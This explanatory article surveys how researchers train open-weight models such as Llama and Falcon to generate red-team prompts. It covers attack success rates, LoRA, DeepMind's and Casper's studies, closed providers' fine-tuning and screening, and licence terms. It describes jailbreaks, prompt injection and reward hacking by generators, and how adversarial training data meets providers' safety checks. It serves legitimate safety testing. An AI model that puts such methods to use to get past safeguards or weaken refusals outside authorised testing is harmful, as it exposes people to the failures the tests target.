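# Training open-weight models such as Llama and Falcon to write red-team prompts when closed models cannot be tuned

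## Why testers want an adversarial model they can train

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. Testers of language models do this mostly with prompts. They record which replies go wrong and report the failures to the developer, who can fix them before users encounter them. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers, covers methods that include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, and prompt injection, in which text the model reads, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that its user or developer did not intend.

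Writing red-team prompts by hand is slow, so since 2022 researchers have given much of the work to a second language model, often one they have trained for the job. The strongest models are closed, so people can use them only through the provider's service, and outsiders mostly cannot train them. Outsiders instead train an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) anyone can download, run and train further, subject to its licence. In 2023 the obvious candidates were Llama, from Meta, and Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. More recent work often uses Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

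### Generator, target and judge

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service bot whose instructions contain a four-digit PIN that it must never reveal. An adversarial generator (papers also call it the attacker or the red-team model) writes a message to the bot, the target. The bot replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a failure. A few lines of code can check for the PIN, but judging something vaguer, such as rudeness to a customer, requires another model or a person. This loop repeats, perhaps thousands of times. If the tester is training the generator, the judge's verdicts determine what it learns to write.

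The usual summary of the outcome is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of attempts on which the judge finds a failure. If 200 messages draw out the PIN 14 times, the ASR is 7%. Lin and colleagues give the standard formula,

$$ASR = \frac{\sum_i I(Q_i)}{|D|}$$

where $D$ is the set of test prompts, $|D|$ is the number of prompts in it, and $I(Q_i)$ equals 1 when the judge finds a failure in the reply to prompt $Q_i$ and 0 when it does not. Most of the trouble sits in $I$. Some researchers look for stock phrases of refusal such as "I am sorry", while others ask a language model to decide, and the two can disagree about the same reply. Even the bank's simple judge would miss a reply that spelled the PIN out in words.

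Papers also differ in whether they count attempts or test goals. ASR@25, for instance, treats a goal as met if any of 25 attempts succeeds. If each attempt against a bot independently has a 7% chance of success, at least one of 25 will succeed about 84% of the time ($1 - 0.93^{25}$). The same bot can therefore look fairly safe or nearly defenceless, depending on which figure a paper reports.

### Where the prompts come from

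People are the oldest source of test prompts, and developers still pay for human-written ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the company worked with more than 50 experts to understand the model's risks. Experts know things that a model that generates prompts may not, but each prompt takes a person's time, and a few dozen people can think of only a limited range of prompts.

A tester can also instruct an existing model to write test prompts. This takes almost no setup and yields as many prompts as the tester wants to pay for. But the prompts stay close to what the model usually writes and to any examples the tester supplied. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue that starting from seed instructions narrows the range of meanings the prompts cover, and they steer their generator with invented personas instead. In the bank's case, an instructed model might produce hundreds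 of courteous requests for the PIN that differ mainly in wording. It would keep producing them whether or not any had worked, unless someone fed the results back into its instructions.

Each time a message extracts the PIN, training makes the generator more likely to write similar messages, so it moves away from its default style and towards the weak points of this particular bot. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for using automated methods in general, since they can adapt to a specific model and find weaknesses unique to it. The NVIDIA team fine-tuned small models such as Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) and reports that their attacks improved substantially, including on goals outside the training set.

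Training also raises the share of prompts that succeed. A model that is only instructed to write attacks can produce many prompts, but most may fail. After training, many can succeed, and each further prompt requires only running the model. Testers also don't always have to start again when the target changes. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, a 2024 paper, describes a way to re-rank a generator's existing prompts for a new target, which the target's developers can use as a quick check while it is still in development.

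### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the tester collects examples of the desired output, such as messages that have already extracted a PIN, and adjusts the model's parameters to make those messages more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the generator writes a message, the judge scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring messages more likely. Because RL doesn't need example messages to copy, it can find prompts that nobody put in the training data, but it can just as easily find prompts that exploit flaws in the judge.

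Updating every parameter of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a layer that used to compute $\theta_0 x$ from its input $x$ now computes

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original matrix, with $k$ rows and $d$ columns. The added matrices are $\theta_A$, with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\theta_B$, with $k$ rows and $r$ columns, where $r$ is far smaller than $k$ or $d$. Because $\theta_B$ usually starts at zero, training begins from the original model. After training, the tester can add the product $\theta_B \theta_A$ to $\theta_0$, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

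A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 8$, the two matrices that LoRA adds hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used that value of $r$ on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and describes LoRA as training under 1% of the weights. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that proposed the method, reports that on GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, it reduces trainable parameters by up to 10,000 times and cuts memory use to a third. These savings are a large part of why a university group can tune a model it could not have built.

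A tester who wants to choose the reward and the training method freely needs the model's parameters, and "open-weight" means only that these are available. "Open-source" means more. In software, it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the source, and the nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training code and data. Companies use the term loosely. Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 as open source, but *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the accompanying paper, describes the training data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. Falcon's developers published 600 billion tokens (word fragments) of their web data, though they trained their largest model on 3.5 trillion. A tester building a generator usually doesn't need the training data.

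### DeepMind in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) came from a large laboratory and set the pattern for later work. It used two copies of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. One wrote questions, and the other, given a hand-written prompt to act as a chatbot, answered them. A smaller Gopher model, which the team had trained to recognise offensive replies, judged the answers.

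The team first asked the generator for a list of questions to put to someone, with no examples, and sampled half a million. Of these, 18,444 (about 3.7%) drew an offensive reply, and nobody had written any of them by hand. The researchers then used some of these questions as examples in the generator's instructions (few-shot prompting), fine-tuned the generator on them, and trained the fine-tuned version with RL. To stop RL from producing the same successful question repeatedly, they added a penalty for straying from the starting model's choice of words, and tried it at three strengths.

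| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Similarity between questions (Self-BLEU; lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| 280B, instructions only | 3.7 | 42.3 |
| 280B, few-shot prompting | 7.7 | 44.3 |
| 280B, supervised fine-tuning | 8.7 | 49.8 |
| 280B, RL, penalty 0.40 | 13.9 | 51.8 |
| 280B, RL, penalty 0.35 | 27.7 | 79.3 |
| 280B, RL, penalty 0.30 | 42.3 | 84.4 |
| 7B, instructions only | 4.3 | 32.5 |
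| 7B, few-shot prompting, strongest setting | 13.4 | 33.7 |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7 | 48.5 |

Training raised the failure rate more than tenfold but made the questions less varied. At the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Researchers call this drift towards a few high-scoring prompts "mode collapse". With the strongest penalty, RL did about as well as the paid adversaries on both failure rate and variety, which is probably the fairest comparison in the table. Supervised fine-tuning compared poorly with few-shot prompting, which found nearly as many failures with more variety and no training.

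The two rows for the smaller model are the relevant ones for testers without a 280-billion-parameter generator. A 7-billion-parameter Gopher, forty times smaller than its target, beat the human rate with prompting alone, although 36% of its questions at that setting were offensive. The result is encouraging, but the target was easy, since it was a 2022 chatbot that relied on a hand-written prompt for its good behaviour. All of these rates also depend on the classifier used as the judge, and Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed one can miss whole kinds of failure.

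Outsiders could not repeat the published method as described. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey, lists Gopher among the models that were not publicly available. The RL runs also used 128 machines with Google's TPU chips, even though the team froze 80% of the generator's layers. A developer may also have a helpful-only model, an internal version without refusal training, to use as a generator. Everyone else has to work with published weights.

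### Working from outside

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), Casper, Lin and colleagues at MIT and Stanford showed that a small, freely downloadable model can work as a red-team prompt generator, using GPT-2-large, an old OpenAI model. They also dropped the assumption that a suitable judge already exists. Before training the generator with RL, they sampled ordinary outputs from the target, had people (or, in one experiment, a classifier standing in for people) label them, and trained a judge on the labels.

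Against GPT-2-xl, a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of the generator, the share of toxic outputs rose from under 1% to 31%. The second target was a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which the group could reach only through OpenAI's service. This access was enough because RL needs only the target's replies, so only the generator's parameters have to be open. However, the group could not see GPT-3's internal activations and had to represent text with a separate OpenAI encoder instead.

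The aim with GPT-3 was to elicit false statements. Contractors labelled 20,000 of its statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. A classifier trained on these labels marked about 30% of GPT-3's ordinary statements as false, compared with 74% of its replies to the trained generator's prompts. The 74% figure calls for some caution because the same classifier supplied the reward for training the generator, and it correctly identified only 44% of the false statements in held-out examples.

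In a control run, Casper and colleagues used a judge trained on an existing set of true and false claims. It classed 95% of the replies as false, an apparently better result, although the replies showed no tendency to be untrue. Many were toxic passages about violence that made no checkable claim. This is reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the scorer's designers did not intend. Mode collapse also recurred when the reward had no term for variety, and the generator aimed at GPT-3 produced the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples.

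### Llama and Falcon in 2023

GPT-2 wrote poorly by the standards of 2023, and its successors at OpenAI were closed. Llama was a stronger model that testers could train. Meta released the first version on 24 February 2023 in sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented it as a model for researchers without large infrastructure. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion version outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of the size, and that the largest was competitive with the best models that Google and DeepMind had described. Meta granted access case by case and only for research, yet IT-Online (2023) reported that it had counted more than 100,000 requests by July. Other groups soon built on Llama. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes Alpaca, which was fine-tuned from the 7-billion version on 52,000 examples, and Vicuna, a version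 of Llama tuned on conversations that users had shared.

Falcon-40B followed in late May. Technology Innovation Institute's *UAE’s Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) announced that it had taken first place, ahead of the 65-billion-parameter Llama, on the open-model ranking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. In Meta's tests, Llama scored higher. Touvron and colleagues report 63.4 for the Llama model and 55.4 for Falcon-40B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and say that for Falcon they used the better of their own result and any published one. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and withheld a 34-billion version because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. Falcon-180B appeared on 6 September and narrowly passed Llama 2 on the Hugging Face ranking, by 68.74 to 67.35, according to KDnuggets' *Fasten Your Seatbelt*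 (2023).

A tester who wanted to train a generator through thousands of rounds of RL would have seriously considered the smaller models, even if larger ones ranked higher. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that Falcon-180B typically needed a server with eight high-end processors just to run, while Falcon-7B ran on consumer hardware.

Even the larger open-weight models trailed the closed models that testers most wanted to probe. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 68.9 on MMLU against 86.4 for GPT-4, and 29.9 against 67.0 on HumanEval, a programming test. Researchers call such a difference between generator and target the capability gap, and usually measure it by benchmark scores. Providers offered customers some fine-tuning of closed models, as a January 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute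 for human-centred AI, noted, but they set the terms. In 2023, outside testers therefore had to choose between instructing a strong model and training a weaker one, and the choice is much the same with newer models.

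## What closed providers let outsiders tune

OpenAI began selling fine-tuning of its closed model GPT-3.5 in 2023 and expanded the service until 2025. It closed the service to new users in May 2026, and by late 2026 the general public could not tune any closed OpenAI model released after April 2025. Microsoft's cloud customers can still tune several older OpenAI models. Testers with access to fine-tuning also face safety checks, which may reject a file of adversarial prompts.

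### OpenAI, 2023 to 2027

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning with GPT-3.5 in August 2023, according to its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). The customer uploads a file of examples and pays for the training run. The tuned model stays on OpenAI's servers, so the customer can send it prompts but can't download its parameters. Fine-tuning was harder to get for GPT-4. In *Model gpt-4-0613 Not Available For Fine-Tuning*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that the documentation listed GPT-4 as tunable but the system refused the job. The same customer had no trouble tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from mid-2024.

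In 2025 OpenAI began offering RL, which it called "reinforcement fine-tuning", for o4-mini, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* that OpenAI at first limited this to verified organisations and opened GPT-4.1 nano to supervised fine-tuning at the same time. The larger GPT-4.1 models followed, and OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists all three sizes. This was probably the best time for an outside tester to tune a closed model to generate prompts, since OpenAI was selling both supervised fine-tuning and RL on models it had released that spring.

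OpenAI is phasing out new fine-tuning jobs in three steps, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will no longer be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

RL tuning ended sooner. OpenAI offered it only on o4-mini, and scheduled that model and all its tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026. According to OpenAI's retirement list as of November 2026, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. A customer who started a GPT-4.1 job just before the January deadline for new jobs would lose the resulting model little more than a week later.

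OpenAI doesn't seem to have opened any GPT-5 or GPT-6 model to public tuning. Its guides from June 2026, ten months after the first GPT-5 came out, list only o4-mini and the GPT-4.1 family as tunable. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that the company will add no new models while it winds down the service, which rules out public tuning of the GPT-6 family. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers leaving GPT-4.1, the same replacement it recommends for GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5. If these recommendations reflect ability, a generator built on GPT-4.1 would be much less capable than OpenAI's current models.

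OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting them is now "cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers also quotes, thinks fine-tuning had become too expensive and risky for both vendors and users.

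The company's reason is plausible for a business that wants invoices in a fixed format, but it applies less well to red teaming. Better instruction-following helps little when the model refuses the instruction, and prompting doesn't adapt the generator to a particular target as training does.

### Microsoft, Google and Anthropic

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and runs its own fine-tuning service, Microsoft Foundry, on a separate timetable. In April 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service, Microsoft (2026) extended RL on o4-mini to 13 Azure regions at lower prices. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers that they could keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September. For o4-mini and the GPT-4.1 family,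 Microsoft planned to allow training until each base model retires and to keep tuned versions running for another year. A red-team prompt generator tuned on Azure would therefore last longer than one tuned at OpenAI, but Microsoft would still switch it off eventually.

Foundry is also where GPT-5 came closest to public tuning. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* still listed RL on GPT-5 as a private preview. At the end of that month, Microsoft announced it "at gated GA" (general availability with restricted access). According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, access is "available by invitation only", and interested customers must ask their account team.

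Foundry also tunes a few open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, but only with supervised fine-tuning. A tester who wants to use RL on these models has to train them elsewhere.

The evidence on Google and Anthropic is much thinner. In one sentence on the blog of Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, Sawers writes that both still offered managed fine-tuning to enterprise customers in May 2026. Gemini was offered through Google's Vertex AI platform, and Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models from several companies. Sawers names neither the versions nor the training methods, so this doesn't show that customers can tune the newest Gemini or Claude.

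| Provider | Newest tunable closed model | Method | Screening | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for existing active customers until 6 January 2027 | Supervised (RL ended with o4-mini) | OpenAI screens files for RL jobs and tests tuned models in 13 categories | November 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini and GPT-4.1 for general customers; GPT-5 by invitation | RL for o4-mini and GPT-5; supervised and preference training for GPT-4.1 | Microsoft checks training files by type of harm and tests tuned models | June 2026; screening as of March 2025 |
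| Google Vertex AI | Gemini; Sawers gives no version | Sawers gives no method | Sawers gives no details | May 2026 |
| Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock | Claude; Sawers gives no version | Sawers gives no method | Sawers gives no details | May 2026 |

(Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and makes the better kind more likely.)

### Fitting a red-team generator into a hosted service

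OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a hosted RL service that appears to offer what a tester needs. The customer uploads up to 50,000 training prompts and defines a grader, which can be a program or a model. The service samples several answers to each prompt and trains the model on the grader's scores.

A generator's score depends on what the target does. In the bank example, the grader would have to send the generator's message to the customer-service bot and check the reply for the PIN. Microsoft's Python graders can't do this because they run without network access. Its model graders come from a short list of OpenAI models, which can rate a message but can't stand in for the bank's bot. A grader that calls the customer's own server would solve the problem, but in June 2026 Microsoft's guide still listed this option as being in private preview. Microsoft also supports tool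 use in RL jobs, so a tester might set up the target as a tool that the generator calls during training, though this takes much more engineering.

If that isn't possible, the tester can have the grader guess which messages would succeed. The generator then learns to write messages that the grader thinks would work, which risks the kind of reward hacking that Casper and colleagues saw in their control run.

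The generator also needs some early successes. OpenAI warns that a model with a 0% success rate at a task can't improve through RL, because RL reinforces good answers the model already sometimes gives. A safety-trained model that declines every request to write an attack would score zero. Researchers with full access avoid this problem by using supervised fine-tuning before RL, as Perez and colleagues did with Gopher. OpenAI's and Microsoft's public services don't allow both steps on any one OpenAI model, because o4-mini supports only RL and the GPT-4.1 models support only supervised and preference training.

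Cost is a smaller obstacle. Microsoft automatically pauses an RL job when its total cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume it.

### Screening of training data and tuned models

Even if the tester has access and a workable grader, the training file must pass the provider's checks. OpenAI automatically screens both training and test data for RL jobs before training starts, "for product safety reasons". Microsoft described a similar check in 2025. If its scan finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job, and it sends the customer a message naming the types of harm, such as hate, self-harm or violence.

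After training, OpenAI runs a second check. It tests the tuned model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold, and blocks its deployment if too many test examples in any category fail. One category, "illicit", covers "content that gives advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts", and OpenAI says even a phrase like "how to shoplift" would fit. Another covers "advice or guidance that violates our policies", so the test also depends on the company's usage policies. OpenAI also screens unfinished models that users keep after pausing a job early.

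These rules make sense for a company that doesn't want to host a model whose safety training a customer has removed, but they are awkward for a tester. A file of prompts that have drawn out harmful replies is likely to contain many phrases like "how to shoplift", and a well-trained generator will produce more of them, so the better the training works, the more likely the model is to fail the check. OpenAI suggests that customers whose models fail use the results to decide which categories to retrain on. For a red-team generator, that would mean training away the behaviour the tester wanted.

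How much a provider's screening of training files restricts testers depends on what they are looking for. Messages that try to coax a PIN out of a bank's bot needn't contain hate, violence or criminal advice. Many prompt injections read like ordinary instructions, so an automated filter might well accept them. Screening probably restricts testers most when they want to know whether a model will help with serious harm. A file that passes may still not be permitted, because the provider's usage policies also cover what the customer does with the tuned model.

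### Access by special arrangement

Providers do make exceptions to their public terms, such as Microsoft's invitations for GPT-5 and the custom models programme that OpenAI expanded in 2024. In that programme, OpenAI's staff work with selected customers on a tuned model. OpenAI also appears to offer different security models to different customers. In its November 2026 list, it tells users of GPT-5.5-cyber, a preview that is being retired, to move to "the most capable cyber model available to you".

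A researcher-access programme that pays for queries makes it cheaper to test a closed target, whichever generator the tester has. Permission to attack the target protects the tester's account, and a version of the model with fewer refusals could write better test prompts. None of these arrangements lets the tester train the model. For that, the provider would have to accept the adversarial training data, waive or adjust the check on the tuned model, and keep that model running for as long as the study needs it.

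A provider that grants exceptions can still decline an applicant or retire the base model halfway through a project, and other groups can't repeat the work unless they get the same access. For an academic group that wants to publish a method, these limits may be a stronger reason to choose an open-weight generator than any single rule about training data.

### Prompting a closed model without training it

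Most testers can still use a strong closed model as the generator without training it. In the simplest version, the tester asks the model for a batch of test prompts. In a better version, the tester gives the model a goal and some advice on writing test prompts, then adds each reply and its score to the instructions so that the model can revise its prompt.

One such procedure is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extends it by trying several revisions at each step and dropping the unpromising ones. For either method, the tester needs access to the generator and the target, a judge, and enough money for repeated queries, but not the parameters of either model.

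What the generator learns this way lasts only as long as the conversation. When the tester moves to a new goal, the model returns to its default behavior unless the tester has saved notes about what worked. Some systems save these notes automatically. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes AutoRedTeamer, a 2025 system that keeps a long-term memory of attack strategies. Such a memory can partly replace training, but the model has to process the stored text again each time, which adds to the cost of each use.

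A bigger problem is that safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, because developers train them to refuse requests for harmful content and a request for a red-team prompt usually states the harmful goal outright. The model cannot reliably tell a tester from someone who wants to misuse the target, so developers often consider it right for the model to refuse both.

Refusals distort the results as well as slowing the work. A generator that will write prompts about rudeness but not about weapons will produce a test that barely covers weapons. It may also comply but write a weak prompt that the target easily refuses. If the tester counts that as a fair attempt, the attack success rate falls and the target looks safer than it is. Testers who rely on a prompted closed model should therefore record how often the generator refuses, and for which goals, next to the success rate.

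Since 2026, some developers have had a model do more of the red-teaming. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode built an agent that plans and runs a whole red-teaming exercise. The tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks from more than 45 attack methods, over 450 "transforms" (ways of rewriting a prompt, such as translation or role-play) and over 130 scorers. It then runs the combination and sorts the findings by severity. If the results are poor, the tester can ask it to try something else.

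Dheekonda and colleagues claim that this reduces weeks of work to hours. The "weeks" are the time a person would spend assembling attacks from existing software libraries, so the claim doesn't compare a prompted generator with a trained one. In their case study, the agent reached an attack success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout, using TAP and a range of transforms, and nobody on the team wrote code for the attacks. Llama Scout is an open-weight model, so the result doesn't establish how the agent would do against a closed one. The team says the novelty is in how the operator works with the system rather than in the attacks.

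Even so, such agents weaken the case for training a generator for routine testing. A company that wants to check its chatbot before launch may get enough from a library of known attacks and an agent that can combine them. OpenAI is pushing its customers in a similar direction. It plans to shut its evaluation platform on 30 November 2026 and sends users to Promptfoo, a tool that can run adversarial prompts against a model from a configuration file. Training is more useful when the known attacks have stopped working, or when the tester needs thousands of varied prompts for one target.

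Some testers ask a closed model for a few hundred example prompts and then fine-tune an open-weight model on them. OpenAI recommends much the same procedure for its own models, with GPT-4.1 producing examples for fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini. Testers who use an open-weight model have to check its licence and the closed provider's terms, which may forbid using outputs to train a rival.

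## What the licences of open models permit

A tester who builds a prompt generator on an open-weight model might train it, run it against someone else's system, use its prompts to train another model, and publish its weights or prompts. A licence can allow some of these uses and restrict others. Most open-weight licences allow the training. They differ more on what users may do with the outputs and what they must do when they publish. The tester also needs permission from whoever runs the target system to attack it, because the company that released the base model can't grant that.

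### Llama

Meta issues a separate licence with each Llama version, so a generator built on Llama 2 in 2023 is still under the 2023 terms. Each licence grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model, which covers fine-tuning, and users own the changes they make. The table compares the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* with the terms on the download pages for *Llama-3.1-405B* and *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

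| | Llama 2 (2023) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use policy | Bans illegal, dangerous and deceptive uses | Nearly the same list | Also bans removing safety measures and interacting with tools designed for unlawful content |
| Using outputs to improve other language models | Forbidden, except for Llama 2 and its derivatives | Allowed | Allowed |
| Name of a published model trained with Llama or its outputs | No rule | Must begin with "Llama" | Must begin with "Llama" |
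| Other duties when publishing weights | Copy of the licence and a notice file | The same, plus a prominent "Built with Llama" | As for Llama 3.1 |
| Companies that need separate permission | Those with over 700 million monthly users | The same | The same |
| Regional limit | None | None | No rights to multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU |

The Llama 2 licence forbids using the model, its outputs or its "results" to "improve any other large language model". This is especially awkward for red teaming, because testers usually look for failures in order to improve the target. If a tester uses Llama 2 to find a weakness in a closed chatbot and helps the developer train on the prompts, the tester has broken the licence on a literal reading. Even a written report that leads to a fix might count as a breach. Only a tester whose target is Llama 2 or a model derived from it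 would clearly be safe.

Meta kept its ban on using Llama outputs to train other large language models in the Llama 3 licence of April 2024, but dropped it three months later in the Llama 3.1 licence. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) compares the two licences line by line and shows the deleted clause. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that users of Llama 3.1 and later versions may train other models on the outputs if they credit Llama. It also says the old restriction covered any AI model, "LLM or otherwise", although the clause mentions only large language models. The difference would matter to someone training a small classifier as a judge on Llama 2 outputs. That person agreed to the licence, not the FAQ, but the FAQ indicates how Meta would probably interpret the clause.

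Under the Llama 3.1 licence, anyone who uses Llama 3.1 or its outputs to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" a model, and then makes that model available, must start the model's name with "Llama". Meta gives the example of a developer who trains an unrelated model on a synthetic dataset generated with Llama 3.1 and must call that model "Llama Xxxx". The same rule seems to apply to a company that attacks its own chatbot with a Llama-based generator and trains the chatbot on the successful prompts, and few companies would rename a product for that reason. Llama therefore suits outside evaluation better than in-house adversarial training.

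A developer who only receives prompts from an outside tester has a better case for ignoring the naming rule, because the developer may never have become a party to the licence. People accept the licence by clicking to agree or by using or distributing the "Llama Materials". Meta's definition of that term covers the models and their documentation but not their outputs.

Llama's user threshold will rarely affect a tester. It applies to companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the Llama version in question came out, so later growth doesn't count.

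Meta withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. Both launch models, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so a tester at a German company can't build a prompt generator on either. According to Meta's FAQ, the same person could do so as an employee of a company based outside the EU, but not for a private project. The clause refers to individuals and companies, so it is unclear whether it covers public universities. European groups that want a Llama generator can use Llama 3.1, which handles only text and has no such limit.

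Every version also requires users to indemnify Meta. If a tester attacks a company's chatbot and the company makes a claim against Meta over the attack, the tester must protect Meta from that claim. Meta can end the licence if a user breaks its terms. The user must then delete the model, so a research group could no longer rerun its experiments.

### Falcon and the permissive licences

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) first released Falcon-40B under its own licence, which was based on Apache 2.0 but with royalties. TII required commercial users to apply for permission, and defined commercial use as use from which the user could reasonably expect directly attributable revenue. A university study would have been free, but a security firm selling red-team tests would have had to pay. These terms lasted only days. On 31 May 2023, a member of Hugging Face's staff changed the licence listed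 on the model's page to Apache 2.0 (julien-c, 2023, *license*), and TII announced the change in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free*.

For the larger Falcon-180B, TII went back to a custom licence. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) bans users from breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others, and defaming, disparaging or harassing people. TII's *falcon-180b / LICENSE* defines the policy as its "latest version from time to time", so TII can change the rules after a tester has downloaded the model, which is a real drawback for a two-year study.

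The Falcon-180B licence also restricts hosting. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that companies may run the model on their own or rented machines, so a tester can rent a cloud server to train a generator. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* quotes the clause on shared instances and managed services based on the model or a derivative, and explains that hosting providers need a separate licence from TII to offer them. A company that sold access to a Falcon-180B red-team generator through a shared online service would probably need that licence too.

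Falcon 3, released in December 2024, has its own licence, and TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) repeats the four bans. TII has since released newer models, including Falcon-H1 in 2025, so a tester has to check the licence file that comes with each model.

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences have no list of banned uses, rules about outputs, naming requirement or user threshold. Under MIT, people who redistribute a model must include the copyright and licence notice. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they have changed, and it gives users a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, as did OpenAI with its open-weight gpt-oss models, and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT.

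In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter multimodal model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (*Muse Glimmer Model Card*, 2026). Willison (2026), in the blog post *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, calls the licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, cites Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, who says the licence is truly open source and free of commercial restrictions. Brock adds that Meta released only the weights, not the training data or code. Apache 2.0 also has no regional limit, so European testers can use Muse Glimmer even though it is multimodal.

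| Model | Licence | Main conditions for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B at release | TII Falcon LLM License 1.0 | Permission and royalties for commercial use |
| Falcon-40B since 31 May 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Include the licence and notices, and mark changed files, when redistributing |
| Falcon-180B | Falcon 180B TII License 1.0 | Four banned uses, which TII may revise, and a separate licence for shared hosting |
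| Falcon 3 | TII Falcon License | The same four banned uses |
| Qwen3, gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | As for Falcon-40B since 31 May 2023 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Include the copyright and licence notice when redistributing |

### Does a ban on harmful content cover a safety test?

Meta's acceptable-use policies for Llama 2, 3.1 and 4 do not mention red teaming. A tester has to infer whether they allow it from clauses that Meta wrote for other uses, and careful readers could disagree.

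On a strict reading, the terms prohibit much red teaming. Users of every version agree not to "generate" unlawful content, and not to create malicious code or "facilitate" its creation. The malware clause has no exception for good motives. If a tester trains a generator to find out whether a coding assistant will write malware, every successful attack produces malware that the generator helped to create.

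The Llama 4 policy strengthens the strict reading. Under it, users may not act "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". A red-team project could do this in two ways, since teaching a safety-trained Llama to write attacks weakens its refusals, and a successful jailbreak gets past the target model's refusals. Meta introduced this ban in its *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, and the Llama 3.1 policy doesn't contain it.

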